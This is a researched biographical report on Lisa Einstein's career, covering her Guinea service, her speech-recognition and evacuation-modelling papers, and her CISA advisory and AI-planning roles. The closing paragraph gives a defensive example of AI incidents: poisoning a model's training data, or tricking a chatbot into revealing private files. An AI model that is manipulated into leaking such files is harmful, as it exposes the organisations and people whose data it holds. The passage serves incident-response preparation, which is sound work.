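# The career of Lisa Einstein, first chief AI officer of the US cybersecurity agency CISA

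## Her education and the agency she later joined

Lisa Einstein is an American technologist who became the first chief artificial intelligence officer of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security. She studied physics and dance at Princeton, taught physics in Guinea as a Peace Corps volunteer, and earned master's degrees in computer science and international policy at Stanford. She joined CISA in 2022 and left in February 2025, six months after she was appointed chief AI officer.

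| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2012 | Third-year physics student at Princeton |
| 2016 to 2018 | Peace Corps volunteer in Guinea |
| 2020 | Stanford's international policy program places her in this year's class |
| 2020 and 2021 | Works on Code in Place, a free online programming course |
| September 2021 | Still a graduate student at Stanford |
| 2022 | Joins CISA as executive director of its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee |
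| 2023 | Becomes CISA's senior adviser for AI |
| August 2024 | Becomes CISA's first chief AI officer |
| February 2025 | Resigns |

SecurityWeek's *CISA Names Lisa Einstein as First Chief AI Officer* gives the dates of her first three federal jobs, and Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025) gives the date of her resignation. The evidence for the years before 2022 is more scattered, consisting of university news items, her own articles, and a set of short biographies that repeat one another almost word for word.

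### CISA and the job of a chief AI officer

Congress created CISA in 2018. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies announced her appointment in *Lisa Einstein to Lead Artificial Intelligence Efforts*, which describes the agency as "the operational lead for federal cybersecurity" and the national coordinator for critical infrastructure security. CISA helps defend the networks of civilian federal departments and can direct those departments to fix a dangerous flaw. The military and the intelligence agencies protect their own systems.

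US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would do crippling damage to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Examples include power, water, banking and telecommunications systems. Private companies own many of these systems, and CISA has little power to give those companies orders, so it works mostly through warnings, advice and free technical help.

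A chief AI officer is the senior official responsible for an agency's own use of AI, including finding where it would help and managing its risks. The role spread through the US government because of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required agencies to establish it, according to Nextgov/FCW. The order also required agencies that oversee an infrastructure sector, such as energy or finance, to assess how AI might make that sector more vulnerable to failure or attack. The Department of Homeland Security had to turn the government's general guidance on AI risk into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, and to run a trial of AI tools that find and repair flaws in government software. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

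CISA's version of the job was broader than the general definition. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, the agency wanted someone to expand and govern its own uses of AI and to make sure its infrastructure partners developed and adopted AI safely. The officer can set rules for CISA's staff but can mostly only advise partners such as water utilities and banks.

### Princeton and Guinea

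Princeton University's *Students bring learning to stage in Spring Dance Festival* (2012) describes Einstein as a third-year physics major who had chosen the university for its dance program. One of the pieces she performed that February, "Phase Transitions", was based on matter changing from gas to liquid to solid, and she happened to be taking a thermodynamics course while the dancers were developing it. *Lisa Einstein*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that made her a fellow in 2023, lists her degree as a BA "in physics and dance". This probably means that she majored in physics and studied dance alongside it, not that she had two majors, since the Princeton article describes many of the festival's dancers as students who trained seriously in dance while majoring in another field.

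A third-year student in early 2012 would normally graduate in 2013. That fits the Freeman Spogli Institute's remark that she had been out of school for five years when she arrived at Stanford, since a two-year degree with the class of 2020 would have begun in 2018. She danced professionally for part of the gap, including with Camille A. Brown and Dancers, according to the French-American Foundation's *Lisa Einstein*, but only biographies mention her dancing career.

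In 2016 she joined the Peace Corps, the US government agency that sends volunteers to work abroad, and went to a village in Guinea, in West Africa. She served there under Let Girls Learn, Michelle Obama's initiative on girls' schooling. According to all her biographies, she taught physics to over 600 students. In *Girls Can't Do Math or Science?*, Einstein (2016) gave a higher figure, writing that she was teaching physics to 820 pupils in grades seven to ten. Nobody has explained the difference, though 820 may have been the enrollment at the start of her first school year. In Scientific American's *Dear Dad*, she wrote that her classes had more than 100 pupils each and were taught in French.

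Only 198 of the 820 students were girls, with 115 in the seventh grade and 50 in the eighth. Nearly everything she published from Guinea was about this imbalance. Her 2016 post on *Scientific American*'s blog network describes a 25-year-old man who announced in front of five girls from his family that girls were no good at mathematics and science. She argued with him for two hours and then wrote a song about it, which he helped her record. She claimed more broadly that denying girls an education underlies many other social problems, much as physics underlies many scientific ones.

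She made the case again in a May 2018 *Scientific American* essay, titled online *Unleashing the Energy Trapped within Undereducated Girls*. The essay uses Albert Einstein's equation, *E* = *mc*², which says that a small mass at rest holds an enormous amount of energy. She wrote that the sunlight reaching the Earth in one second is equivalent to about four pounds of mass. A 40-pound girl therefore holds ten times as much energy as that sunlight, and the 132 million girls then out of school hold 1.32 billion times as much. The physics is sound, since sunlight delivers roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ joules to the Earth each second, and dividing by the square of the speed of light gives 1.9 kilograms, or a little over four pounds. But the calculation is a metaphor for wasted talent and offers no evidence about the effects of schooling.

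*A Poem About Teaching* (Einstein, 2017) begins with a girl whose father married her off after she failed the exam for high school. In the full text, which also appears as *Defending Girls’ Right to Learn Is Why I Joined the Peace Corps*, Einstein lists in rhyme the benefits of educating girls: earnings 20 percent higher for each year a girl stays in school, infant mortality 10 percent lower, smaller families and less poverty. She credits "many studies" and quotes the World Bank. The poem is advocacy, and it gives the figures without the qualifications an economist would attach, such as how much of the gain comes from schooling itself and how much from the kind of family that keeps a daughter in school.

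Her time in Guinea also led her to computing. Code in Place, a programming course she later worked on, says in the notes to a podcast about its volunteers that her pupils were eager to learn about computers, so she set out to study computer science to teach them. With Moussa Doumbouya, a Guinean who also taught on the course, she founded GNCode to prepare Guineans for the spread of digital technology. She and some of her pupils had already started the Association des Jeunes pour la Défense des Droits des Enfants, a Guinean organization that promotes girls' education and campaigns against early marriage. The biographies mention both groups but give no figures for their results.

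### Two degrees at Stanford

At Stanford she enrolled in the Ford Dorsey Master's in International Policy, a two-year professional degree that ends in a capstone project, and specialized in cyber policy and security. She told the university that during her Peace Corps service she had read more than a hundred books on subjects including international affairs, development and politics, and wanted to study them properly. Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist who led the program, recalled that her group was one of the first to take its capstone sequence on policy problem-solving. She took a master's in computer science at the same time, with a concentration in artificial intelligence.

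The Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies calls her "Stanford's first dual master's degree recipient" in the two subjects, and *Lisa Einstein*, her biography on the website of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), repeats the claim without further explanation. It probably means that she was the first to combine these two degrees, since many people have earned two master's degrees at Stanford. It is unclear whether the university offered a formal joint track or she completed the two degrees separately. The claim appears only in her official biographies and Stanford's own publicity.

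The dates of her studies are less certain. The Freeman Spogli Institute states that she graduated from the policy program in 2020. Coursera's *Lisa Einstein*, a profile on the online teaching platform, lists her as a master's candidate in both computer science and cyber policy, and as a teaching assistant and course manager in the fall of 2020 for a class on technology, democracy and that year's election. When Movroydis interviewed her on September 17, 2021, for the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford, he introduced her as a Stanford student.

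The simplest explanation is that she finished the policy degree in 2020 and stayed on for the computer science one. But "class of 2020" may refer to the group she entered with, and she may have completed both degrees later. Neither Stanford account gives a date for the computer science degree. If the Hoover interview describes her status correctly, she finished it after mid-September 2021.

### The online coding course

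According to her biographies, she helped organize a free virtual class during the COVID-19 pandemic that taught introductory coding to 22,000 students from 148 countries "by mobilizing 2000 volunteer teaching assistants". The class, Code in Place, offered the first half of CS106A, Stanford's large introductory programming course, to anyone over 18 with access to a computer. Computer science professors Chris Piech and Mehran Sahami founded the class in the spring of 2020, according to The Stanford Daily's *A look at Code in Place* (2021).

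Students watched lectures, completed programming assignments in Python, and met once a week for 40 minutes in groups of about a dozen. A volunteer called a section leader taught each group. Each new volunteer made room for about ten more students, so the size of the course depended on how many people volunteered to teach.

The 22,000 students in the biographies seem to be the total of two separate classes, which the biographies present as one. The Stanford AI Lab (2021) counted 10,428 students and 908 volunteer teachers in 2020, then over 12,000 students and 1,120 teachers in 2021. Together these come to a little over 22,400 students and 2,028 teachers, which matches the biographies. The figure of 148 countries is for 2021 alone, as DT Next's *Education Evolved* (2021), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, shows. The organizers counted 120 countries for 2020.

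Einstein was a section leader and a member of the administrative team, according to the podcast notes. She also signed the public call for volunteers for the second year, Scientific American's *How We Got More Than 10,000 Students from 120 Countries*, with the course's instructors: Piech, Sahami and Julie Zelenski, a Stanford lecturer who had joined them. The four asked for people who knew basic Python and could spare about five hours a week for five weeks, with no grading. This is direct evidence that she helped to recruit teachers, but it does not show how many of the 2,000 volunteers came through her efforts. The team page of Code in Place lists her among well over a hundred people who built the course, so it is fair to say that she helped to organize it, but not to claim a larger role.

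A Stanford team also tested AI teaching in the 2021 class. The team trained a neural network on old exams that instructors had marked, then had it comment on students' answers to a test. Students agreed with 97.9 percent of its comments and 96.7 percent of those from human instructors. Einstein's biography for the Black Hat security conference lists "AI-augmented education" among her research subjects at Stanford, but the *New York Times* report names Chelsea Finn and Mike Wu as builders of this system and does not mention her.

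### H.R. McMaster's research team

While at Stanford, she also worked for H.R. McMaster, a retired lieutenant general and former national security adviser to President Trump who was by then a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution. According to her biographies from CNAS, Stanford and Black Hat, she led his research team on emerging technologies and geopolitics. The biographies don't include the team's size, what it produced or when she led it.

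The Hoover interview confirms part of this. McMaster's chief of staff, Chelsea Berkey, calls Einstein "a graduate student on our team", and McMaster mentions student research assistants. Nobody in the interview mentions a technology group or says that Einstein led one. The conversation was about something else, so she may well have led one without it coming up, but the biographies are the only evidence that she did.

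Her comments in the interview give some idea of what she took from the work. McMaster's book *Battlegrounds* emphasizes "strategic empathy", the historian Zachary Shore's term for trying to understand what drives other people, including adversaries. Einstein connected it with Guinea, where she had seen how badly policymakers and the press could misunderstand her friends, and argued that policymakers need to listen first to the people who live with their policies. The interview was prompted by the evacuation of Afghans from Kabul in August 2021, when Einstein offered to help Berkey and became her deputy.

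## Her Stanford research on speech recognition and evacuations

Einstein co-wrote two computer science papers at Stanford, one in 2021 on speech recognition for people in West Africa who cannot read, and one in 2022 on deciding whom to let into an airport during an evacuation. She and her colleagues released the code for both, so this work is easier to check than most of what her biographies say about those years.

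### Speech recognition for people who cannot read

Someone who cannot read can answer a phone call but usually can't save a contact or send a text message. In the Scientific American article *Why AI Needs to Be Able to Understand All the World's Languages*, Einstein and her two co-authors describe asking Aissatou, a new friend from a village in Guinea, to add their numbers to her phone. She answered in Susu that she couldn't, because she had not gone to school. Voice commands might have helped her, but at the time Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa did not support any African language.

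Speech recognition software normally learns from many hours of transcribed recordings, but almost none existed for the languages of Guinea. In *Using Radio Archives for Low-Resource Speech Recognition*, Doumbouya, Einstein and Piech (2021) looked for a way to develop speech recognition for Maninka, Pular and Susu despite this shortage. About 10 million people speak these languages, mainly in seven countries, and in six of those countries most adults cannot read.

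The team used radio because it is plentiful even where written material is scarce. Six Guinean stations donated their archives, and the team took 17,091 random 30-second clips from them, or 142 hours in total. The clips contain more than ten languages, along with music, phone calls and background noise, and they have no transcripts.

The team also recorded 10,083 short labeled clips of the words that a simple phone assistant would need. In French and each of the three Guinean languages, these were a wake word, seven commands such as "add a person", the ten digits, and the words for "mom" and "dad". Those 80 utterances, plus 25 common Guinean first names, make 105 in total. The 49 speakers made most of the recordings on a laptop and two phones at once, so that the software would learn to work with different microphones. The team states that all participants were adults but also gives the speakers'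 ages as 5 to 76, without explaining the contradiction.

They used wav2vec, a method developed at Facebook, to learn from the unlabeled radio recordings. It trains a neural network, called an encoder, to pick out the true continuation of a recording from among decoys. The encoder thereby learns to convert sound into numbers that capture the sound's important features. A much smaller network can then learn to recognize words from these numbers with relatively few labeled examples.

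Facebook had trained an encoder on 960 hours of English audiobooks. The team trained a second one on the Guinean radio recordings with the same settings, but on two graphics cards instead of Facebook's 16. They compared the two encoders on two tasks, using spectrograms as a baseline. A spectrogram records how strong each frequency is over time.

The first task was to tell whether a radio clip was in Maninka, Pular or Susu. The small network was right 79.09 percent of the time with the radio encoder, 65.15 percent with the English one and 60 percent with spectrograms. Guessing would give about 33 percent. But the team had only 84 clips for this task, 28 in each language. In each of ten rounds, they trained the network on a random 60 percent of the clips and tested it on the remaining 33 or so. The radio encoder's lead over the English one therefore amounts to four or five clips a round. Most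 of that lead came from Maninka, where accuracy rose from 58 to 88 percent, while for Susu it rose only from 60 to 63 percent.

The test clips were also different clips from the same archives as the radio encoder's training audio, so some of the advantage may come from familiarity with those stations' presenters and sound quality. There is some evidence that the encoder learned about the languages themselves. The researchers found that the moments in each clip that most influenced the network's answer lasted 40 to 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of a single speech sound. With the radio encoder, these sounds clustered more clearly by language. A test on stations not in the training data would be more convincing.

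The second task was to identify which of the 105 utterances a speaker had said. The radio encoder scored 88.01 percent, about the same as the English encoder's 88.79 percent and well above the 74.05 percent for spectrograms. The figure of 88.1 percent in the paper's introduction is probably the radio encoder's score with a small error. Training on 142 hours of noisy radio worked about as well as training on 960 hours of clean audiobooks. For the phone assistant itself, though, the team could have used Facebook's English encoder without collecting any radio recordings.

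Doumbouya and colleagues considered the software ready for use in an assistant that manages contacts. A user would say the wake word, ask to add a contact, and then say the name and the number. If the assistant recognized each digit with 88 percent accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get a nine-digit number right only about a third of the time (0.88⁹ ≈ 0.32). The researchers expected better accuracy in practice, because the wake word identifies the language and the assistant has only a few words to choose from at each step. Their expectation is reasonable, but the assistant would need nearly 99 percent accuracy on each digit to get 90 percent of phone numbers right. The team tested the software on recordings and did not report a trial with people who cannot read.

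Einstein is the second of three authors, and the paper does not specify what each contributed. It lists Doumbouya under GNCode, the group he and Einstein had founded, Piech under Stanford, and Einstein under both. They did most of the research in Guinea, with help from relatives and friends and from a local organization that lent them an office with fairly reliable electricity. However, the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies writes that she co-developed the models in her role leading McMaster's research team. The institute probably conflated two things she was doing at the same time, since the paper's affiliations and acknowledgments do not mention McMaster or the Hoover Institution.

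The institute also calls these the first AI speech recognition models for the three languages. The authors made the same claim, to the best of their knowledge, and acknowledged the limited vocabulary. The models choose among 105 fixed utterances and cannot transcribe ordinary conversation.

Other researchers have since reused the recordings. Elmadany, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Voice of a Continent*, included both collections in a benchmark for African speech technology and found public data for only 61 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages and dialects. Speech recognition has also advanced a great deal. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, released a system from Meta that transcribes over 1,600 languages, using much larger encoders of the wav2vec family. It covers Susu but not Guinea's Maninka or Pular, only relatives of them such as Western Maninkakan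 and Pulaar. Speakers can add a missing language with a handful of transcribed recordings, but the system transcribes it less accurately.

### Helping Afghans leave Kabul

The second paper is about a crisis in which Einstein had volunteered. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Afghans who had worked with the United States began writing to McMaster's office for help. Fourteen students joined what became the Hoover Afghanistan Relief Team, with Einstein as deputy to Berkey, McMaster's chief of staff. The students collected people's details in a database, wrote letters of recommendation for visa applications, and passed organized lists to the military and the State Department. By mid-September they were in touch with about 1,000 people.

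Einstein helped another student, Sylvie Ashford, standardize the team's central spreadsheet. She told Movroydis that she had worried about duplicating other people's efforts until a State Department official said the data was well organized and had helped some people get into the airport. Her account is the only evidence that the data helped people get in, and she did not say how many.

Several of her former classmates were doing similar work, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Master’s Program Alumni and Students Connect to Withdraw Civilians from Afghanistan*. One of them, Wren Elhai, had volunteered for the State Department's Afghanistan task force and helped Berkey understand what officials could use. Einstein and her co-authors later thanked him in the evacuation paper for his "critical insights".

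An Afghan with a US green card wrote to Einstein on August 20 that he had tried to get within 50 feet of the Marines at one airport gate, in a crowd he estimated at 15,000, and had given up. Officials then phoned him and directed him to several other gates, where Taliban fighters turned him away.

### The evacuation model

The United States evacuated nearly 124,000 people that August. Marines at the gates had to decide quickly whom to let in, following instructions from Washington and their own judgment. Einstein, Moss and Kochenderfer (2022) modeled this choice in *Prioritizing emergency evacuations under compounding levels of uncertainty* as a Markov decision process, which represents a series of choices made under uncertainty. Mykel Kochenderfer directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, which hosts the paper's code. Einstein was still a part-time research adviser there when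 she became CISA's chief AI officer, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies.

The model has one gate and one aircraft, with 500 seats and 1,200 time steps until departure. At each step a family arrives and a Marine accepts or rejects it. The "state" at each step consists of the seats left, the time left, the family's size (from 1 to 13) and its priority category. The last family may overfill the plane, so the seats left can range from 500 down to −12. This gives 513 × 1,201 × 13 × 5 states, plus one for the end of the process, or 40,047,346 in total.

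An accepted family has an 80 percent chance of boarding. If it does not board, its seats stay free. Rejecting a family earns nothing, and accepting one earns a reward for each member, with the amount depending on the category.

| Category | Estimated number of people | Reward per person |
|---|---|---|
| American citizens | 14,786 | 100 |
| Special Immigrant Visa applicants, who had worked with the US military | 123,000 | 25 |
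| Other Afghans at risk because of US ties ("P1/P2") | 604,500 | 5 |
| Other vulnerable Afghans | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Members of the terrorist group ISIS-K | 20 | −500 |

Einstein and her coauthors based the rewards on US government statements and conversations with officials, and did not claim the numbers were exactly right. Accepting a family of eight special-visa applicants scores 25 points per person, or 200 in total, and accepting one American citizen scores 100. The family scores twice as much but needs eight times as many seats. Accepting the family is better if the plane would otherwise leave with empty seats, but may be worse if enough citizens are still likely to arrive.

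The best policy compares each family with what its seats could earn later. Let *V*(*c*, *t*) be the total reward the Marine can expect with *c* seats and *t* steps left, before the next family appears. For a family of size *f* whose members are worth *v* each, the Marine should accept when

*f* × *v* ≥ 0.8 × [*V*(*c*, *t* − 1) − *V*(*c* − *f*, *t* − 1)].

The left side is the reward for accepting the family. The expression in brackets is the future reward lost if the family takes its seats, and 0.8 is the chance that it will. A computer can find *V* by working backward from departure, when no future reward remains.

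The resulting policy changes as the flight gets closer. With plenty of time and seats, it accepts only citizens and special-visa applicants. With little time and many seats left, it also accepts larger families from the two lower Afghan categories. With plenty of time but few seats, it reserves them for citizens.

### How the optimized policy compared with simple rules

The team tested its policies and eight simpler rules on 1,000 simulated evacuations. Some of the simulated families claimed a higher priority than they had. The team gave the policies only these claims but scored the results using each family's true category.

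| Policy | Average reward | People accepted | Citizens among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized, basic version | 12,113 | 630 | 42 |
| Optimized, allowing for false claims | 12,120 | 630 | 42 |
| Optimized, allowing for an uncertain population | 11,004 | 630 | 40 |
| Optimized, allowing for both | 9,664 | 630 | 40 |
| Basic optimized policy, then citizens only for the last 200 steps | 11,402 | 543 | 42 |
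| Citizens and special-visa applicants only | 11,401 | 567 | 36 |
| Citizens only, then basic optimized policy for the last 200 steps | 8,495 | 622 | 51 |
| Citizens only | 5,308 | 78 | 51 |
| Citizens, special-visa applicants and P1/P2 | 4,907 | 628 | 10 |
| Everyone, or everyone who does not claim to be in ISIS-K | 3,097 | 628 | 6 |
| Random choice | 3,094 | 627 | 5 |

The number accepted can exceed 500 because, on average, a fifth of accepted families do not board. Accepting only citizens leaves most of the plane empty, since 78 admissions fill about 62 seats. Accepting everyone fills it with whoever arrives first. Turning away people who say they belong to ISIS-K makes no difference, because ISIS-K members in the model almost never identify themselves.

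Einstein and colleagues emphasize that the optimized policy earned over twice as much as the citizens-only rule. But that rule is a weak baseline, and the optimized policy beat the best two simple rules by only about 6 percent. One of these follows the optimized policy for the first 1,000 steps, so it is not really simple. The other accepts only citizens and special-visa applicants. An officer could explain it to a Marine in a sentence, and it earned 94 percent of the optimized policy's reward. The 712-point lead is probably real, since every policy faced the same 1,000 sets of arrivals, but the averages have standard errors of 254 and 231.

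The ranking also depends on the rewards. If every evacuee counted equally, accepting everyone would do about as well as the optimized policy, with 628 people accepted against 630. If only citizens counted, the citizens-only rule would win by 51 to 42. The computer can calculate a new best policy for any set of rewards, but someone has to choose the rewards first.

The reward of −500 for admitting an ISIS-K member is especially debatable. Admitting one cancels out the benefit of admitting five American citizens. An ISIS-K bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans outside the airport on August 26, 2021, and many officials would probably have set a much larger penalty for letting an attacker inside. A large enough penalty could make the optimized policy much more selective.

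The team concluded that modeling more uncertainty complicated the problem without improving the results. The evidence for this is stronger for uncertainty about false claims than for uncertainty about the population. Allowing for false claims raised the score only negligibly, from 12,113 to 12,120, and the team could calculate the best policy exactly in both cases. They inferred that trusting people's claims helps an evacuation overall, while acknowledging the security risks. That inference depends on how often the simulated families lied, which the team had to estimate.

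When the makeup of the crowd was also uncertain, the problem was too large to solve exactly, so the team used an approximate method. The score fell to 11,004, and to 9,664 with both kinds of uncertainty, which is below the score for the simple rule for citizens and special-visa applicants. Much of this drop probably comes from the approximate method, because a perfect solution that correctly allowed for the uncertainty should do at least as well, on average, as one that ignored it. The extra modeling seems not to have been worthwhile with the tools the team used, but information about the crowd could still be useful.

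### Her published view on algorithms and human judgment

Einstein and colleagues proposed using the policy for training before a crisis, not running it automatically at a gate. This training could include tabletop exercises, where participants talk through their response to an invented incident. Officials could change the rewards, see who would be left behind, and debate the result while they could still change the plan. CISA ran tabletop exercises on AI incidents while Einstein worked there.

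They asked whether such a tool would only tell people what they already knew, or would be irrelevant in the chaos of a real evacuation. They answered that discussing the trade-offs would be useful even if events later forced different choices. Writing the numbers down makes explicit the value a policy places on different people. They argued that a rule such as "citizens only" already places a value on everyone else, because it is the best policy only if the reward for evacuating other people is small, zero or negative.

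The model leaves out much of what went wrong in Kabul. It assumes a known departure time and fixed priorities, and the Marine's decisions have no effect on who arrives next. Officials told the team that letting people in at one gate could cause dangerous surges and force the gate to close. The model also has no category for permanent residents, such as the green card holder who wrote to Einstein. The team suggested adding one in future work, along with multiple gates.

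Einstein and her co-authors wrote that people should be "very cautious about fully replacing human decision makers with algorithms". They cited Stanford's hospital, which used an algorithm in 2020 to decide which employees would get the COVID-19 vaccine first. The algorithm gave priority to older staff, so many younger doctors in training missed out even though they worked more closely with COVID-19 patients. For high-stakes decisions, the researchers recommended using algorithms to support or train the people in charge, with advice from ethicists and local experts.

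## Advisory committee work and AI planning at CISA, 2022 to 2024

Einstein joined CISA in 2022, the year she and her co-authors published the evacuation paper. Her first job there, executive director of the Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, had no particular connection with AI. The committee was a panel of outside experts that advised the agency's director. In 2023 she also became senior adviser for AI, and her Black Hat biography still listed both titles in August 2024.

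### Her two fellowships

At some point Einstein was a staff fellow at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy nonprofit. GovCon Wire's *CISA Names Lisa Einstein as Chief AI Officer* cites her LinkedIn profile for this, and her biography on govCDOiq, a website about federal data officials, also mentions the fellowship. Neither source includes the fellowship's dates or a host agency.

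FAS may have arranged Einstein's first job at CISA, though there is no direct evidence that it did. FAS runs a program that places scientists and technologists in federal agencies, often for a year. According to its *Impact Fellowship FAQ* (2023), FAS draws up a shortlist and the agency picks from it. Most fellows then work at the agency as contractors through FAS, funded by philanthropic donors, though a few become FAS employees. A "staff fellow" might be one of those few, but FAS calls people in this program Impact Fellows, so Einstein may have held a different kind of fellowship.

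Her other fellowship is better documented. On January 30, 2023, CNAS (2023) announced 24 Shawn Brimley Next Generation National Security Fellows and listed Einstein by her committee title. The others included military officers, congressional staff and a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. The program offered leadership training through monthly talks and small private discussions with people who had held senior posts. CNAS describes the 2026 version as year-long and part-time, so Einstein could probably do hers while working at CISA.

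### How the advisory committee worked

Congress provided for the committee in the defense act for fiscal year 2021. Jen Easterly, CISA's director at the time, described its first meeting in *Welcome to our Cybersecurity Advisory Committee*. She had appointed 23 members and asked them to start with five subjects, each with its own subcommittee: the cybersecurity workforce, basic security habits, relations with hackers who look for flaws, false information about critical infrastructure, and the risk of one failure spreading through many systems. By 2023 the members included executives from Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard, a former mayor of Austin, and Jeff Moss of the hacker conference DEF CON.

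The director chose the questions, and a subcommittee studied each one in private and drafted recommendations. The full committee then debated and voted on them in a meeting. CISA's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Cybersecurity Advisory Committee Bylaws* required the committee to send an approved report to the director within 14 days. The director then had 90 days to reply in writing, with an action plan for each recommendation she accepted and a reason for each one she rejected.

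Easterly rejected very little of the committee's advice. At the March 2023 meeting, she announced that CISA had accepted, in full or in part, all 29 recommendations from September 2022, according to CISA's minutes (2023). This is unsurprising, since the director appointed the members and set their questions, and accepting advice is easier than carrying it out. After another round of votes in December, CISA (2023) put the total at 135 recommendations.

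According to CISA's minutes (2023), the committee recommended in September 2023 that the agency build a national cybersecurity alert system with several levels of risk, based on the alerts it already issued. The committee also recommended more help for communities that have little capacity to defend themselves against the sophisticated hackers who target them, and a survey of how CISA's staff felt about their jobs. Easterly then asked most of the subcommittees to pause while CISA prepared its replies.

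### What an executive director did

Federal law requires each federal advisory committee to have a designated federal officer, a government employee who makes sure the committee follows the rules. At CISA this officer approved agendas, attended every meeting, and could adjourn a meeting in the public interest. The officer was also responsible for the minutes, the attendance records, and a list of all the committee's recommendations.

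Megan Tsuyi held this post, according to CISA's minutes for December 2023 and two later sets. She had also opened the June and September 2023 meetings and explained at the March meeting which law governs the committee, so she was probably the designated officer throughout that year. CISA's May 2023 bylaws describe the officer's duties at length but do not mention an executive director.

Einstein's title therefore seems to have been CISA's own creation, with no legal duties. CISA's announcement of her promotion confirms that she had held the title since 2022 but does not describe the work. The most likely arrangement, a guess based on the two titles, is that Tsuyi handled procedure while Einstein managed the committee's work for Easterly, for example by helping to frame its questions and coordinating the agency's replies.

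The advisory committee's minutes list Einstein, without a title, among the CISA participants at the meetings in March, June and September 2023 and in June 2024. They do not record anything she said or did, but this is weak evidence about how much she contributed, because they mostly summarize remarks by committee members and CISA's leaders. Members did most of the drafting in subcommittees, which kept their discussions and working papers private.

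The committee's public work in 2023 also had little to do with AI. None of the six subcommittees focused on AI, and none of the recommendations in the September minutes mentions it. The December votes were about operational collaboration and programming languages that prevent common memory errors. At the June 2024 meeting, Easterly said she would add AI to the work of two subcommittees, one on open source software and the other on secure-by-design products, according to CISA's minutes (2024).

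The subcommittee on open source software produced a recommendation that mentioned AI. It built on "reproducible" builds, which let anyone detect hidden changes by compiling a program's published source code and checking that the result is identical to the program the developer distributed. CISA's minutes (2024) show that in October 2024 the committee voted that CISA should extend this idea to open source AI models by encouraging developers to provide information about the model and the data behind it. This is harder for AI than for ordinary software because someone who downloads a finished model cannot rebuild it without the training data. Even with the data, repeating the training can be very expensive and may not give exactly the same model. Einstein had become chief AI officer by then, but she is not on the list of participants, and the minutes contain no evidence that she contributed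 to the recommendation.

The committee lost all its members on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office. Benjamine Huffman, the acting secretary of homeland security, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). A letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) urged Huffman's successor, Kristi Noem, to reinstate the members or quickly appoint others, and warned that the dismissals would delay work required by law. In March the department gave notice that it was ending its discretionary committees, which it is free to abolish. That notice probably did not apply to CISA's committee, because CISA's bylaws describe it as statutory.

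### Senior adviser for AI

CISA had used AI for years before Einstein became its senior adviser on the subject. It used AI to analyze threat information, process reports of security flaws and take apart malicious software, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer*. Her job was to help the agency plan what to do next and to carry out some of the tasks in the 2023 AI executive order.

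Three projects from this period are on record, and descriptions of her part in them vary.

| Project | Her part, according to Axios | Who did the work, according to CISA |
|---|---|---|
| AI Roadmap | "Helped craft" it | The whole agency |
| First AI tabletop exercise | "Facilitated" it | The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative |
| Vulnerability detection pilot | "Led" it | A CISA "pilot team" |

CISA gave Axios the news of her promotion as an exclusive, so the agency probably supplied these descriptions too. Its own pages about the three projects do not mention her, but government publications usually credit an office instead of its staff. The evidence for her role therefore comes mainly from coverage of her promotion and from her biographies.

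### The AI Roadmap

CISA published its AI Roadmap in November 2023, about two weeks after President Biden signed the executive order. According to CISA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the plan had three aims: to use AI to improve cybersecurity, to protect AI systems from attack, and to deter people from using AI against critical infrastructure. The agency divided the work into five "lines of effort":

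- Use AI tools in CISA's own work, within the law and with protections for privacy and civil liberties.
- Help government agencies and companies adopt AI software that is secure by design.
- Assess the threats that AI poses to critical infrastructure and recommend ways to reduce them.
- Work with the rest of the government, and with other countries, on AI policy and security practices.
- Train CISA's staff in AI and recruit people who already know about it.

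"Secure by design" means that the manufacturer builds security into a product from the start, so customers don't have to add it later. CISA already applied this principle to ordinary software. The roadmap extended it to AI, on the grounds that AI systems are software and need the same basic protections, even if they also have their own weaknesses.

Accounts differ on how large a role Einstein had in the roadmap. FedScoop's *CISA names Lisa Einstein as its first chief AI officer* credits her with "a central role", while her biography at Stanford's HAI credits her with leading both its "development and implementation". She may well have led the drafting, since CISA says she had led its AI efforts since 2023. But the roadmap's five lines of effort involved hiring, international agreements, advice to industry and the agency's own technical services, and an adviser would have depended on other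 offices to do most of this. She more likely coordinated the work than directed all of it.

In April 2024, the government released AI safety and security guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, which the executive order had also called for. Neither Axios nor Einstein's Stanford biography mentions her helping to write them.

### The first AI tabletop exercise

On June 13, 2024, CISA held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, working on a simulated cybersecurity incident that involved a system using AI. CISA named 13 of the companies in its announcement, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Palantir, along with smaller firms that specialize in AI security. The FBI, the National Security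 Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice also took part.

Fifteen companies took part in the exercise, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*. CISA did not release details of the exercise's three modules at the time. Participants discussed what counts as an AI security incident, what information they would need to share, and how companies and the government could best work together.

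Clayton Romans, a CISA official who helped run the agency's partnership with industry, told CyberScoop that an incident might endanger an AI system or one that AI had created. An attacker might, for instance, corrupt the data a model learns from, or trick a company's chatbot into revealing private files. A security team used to stolen passwords and malicious software might not recognize either as an attack, or know whom to call. Many AI companies were also new to working with CISA, and Romans wanted them to agree on basic terms with the firms that had worked with it for years.

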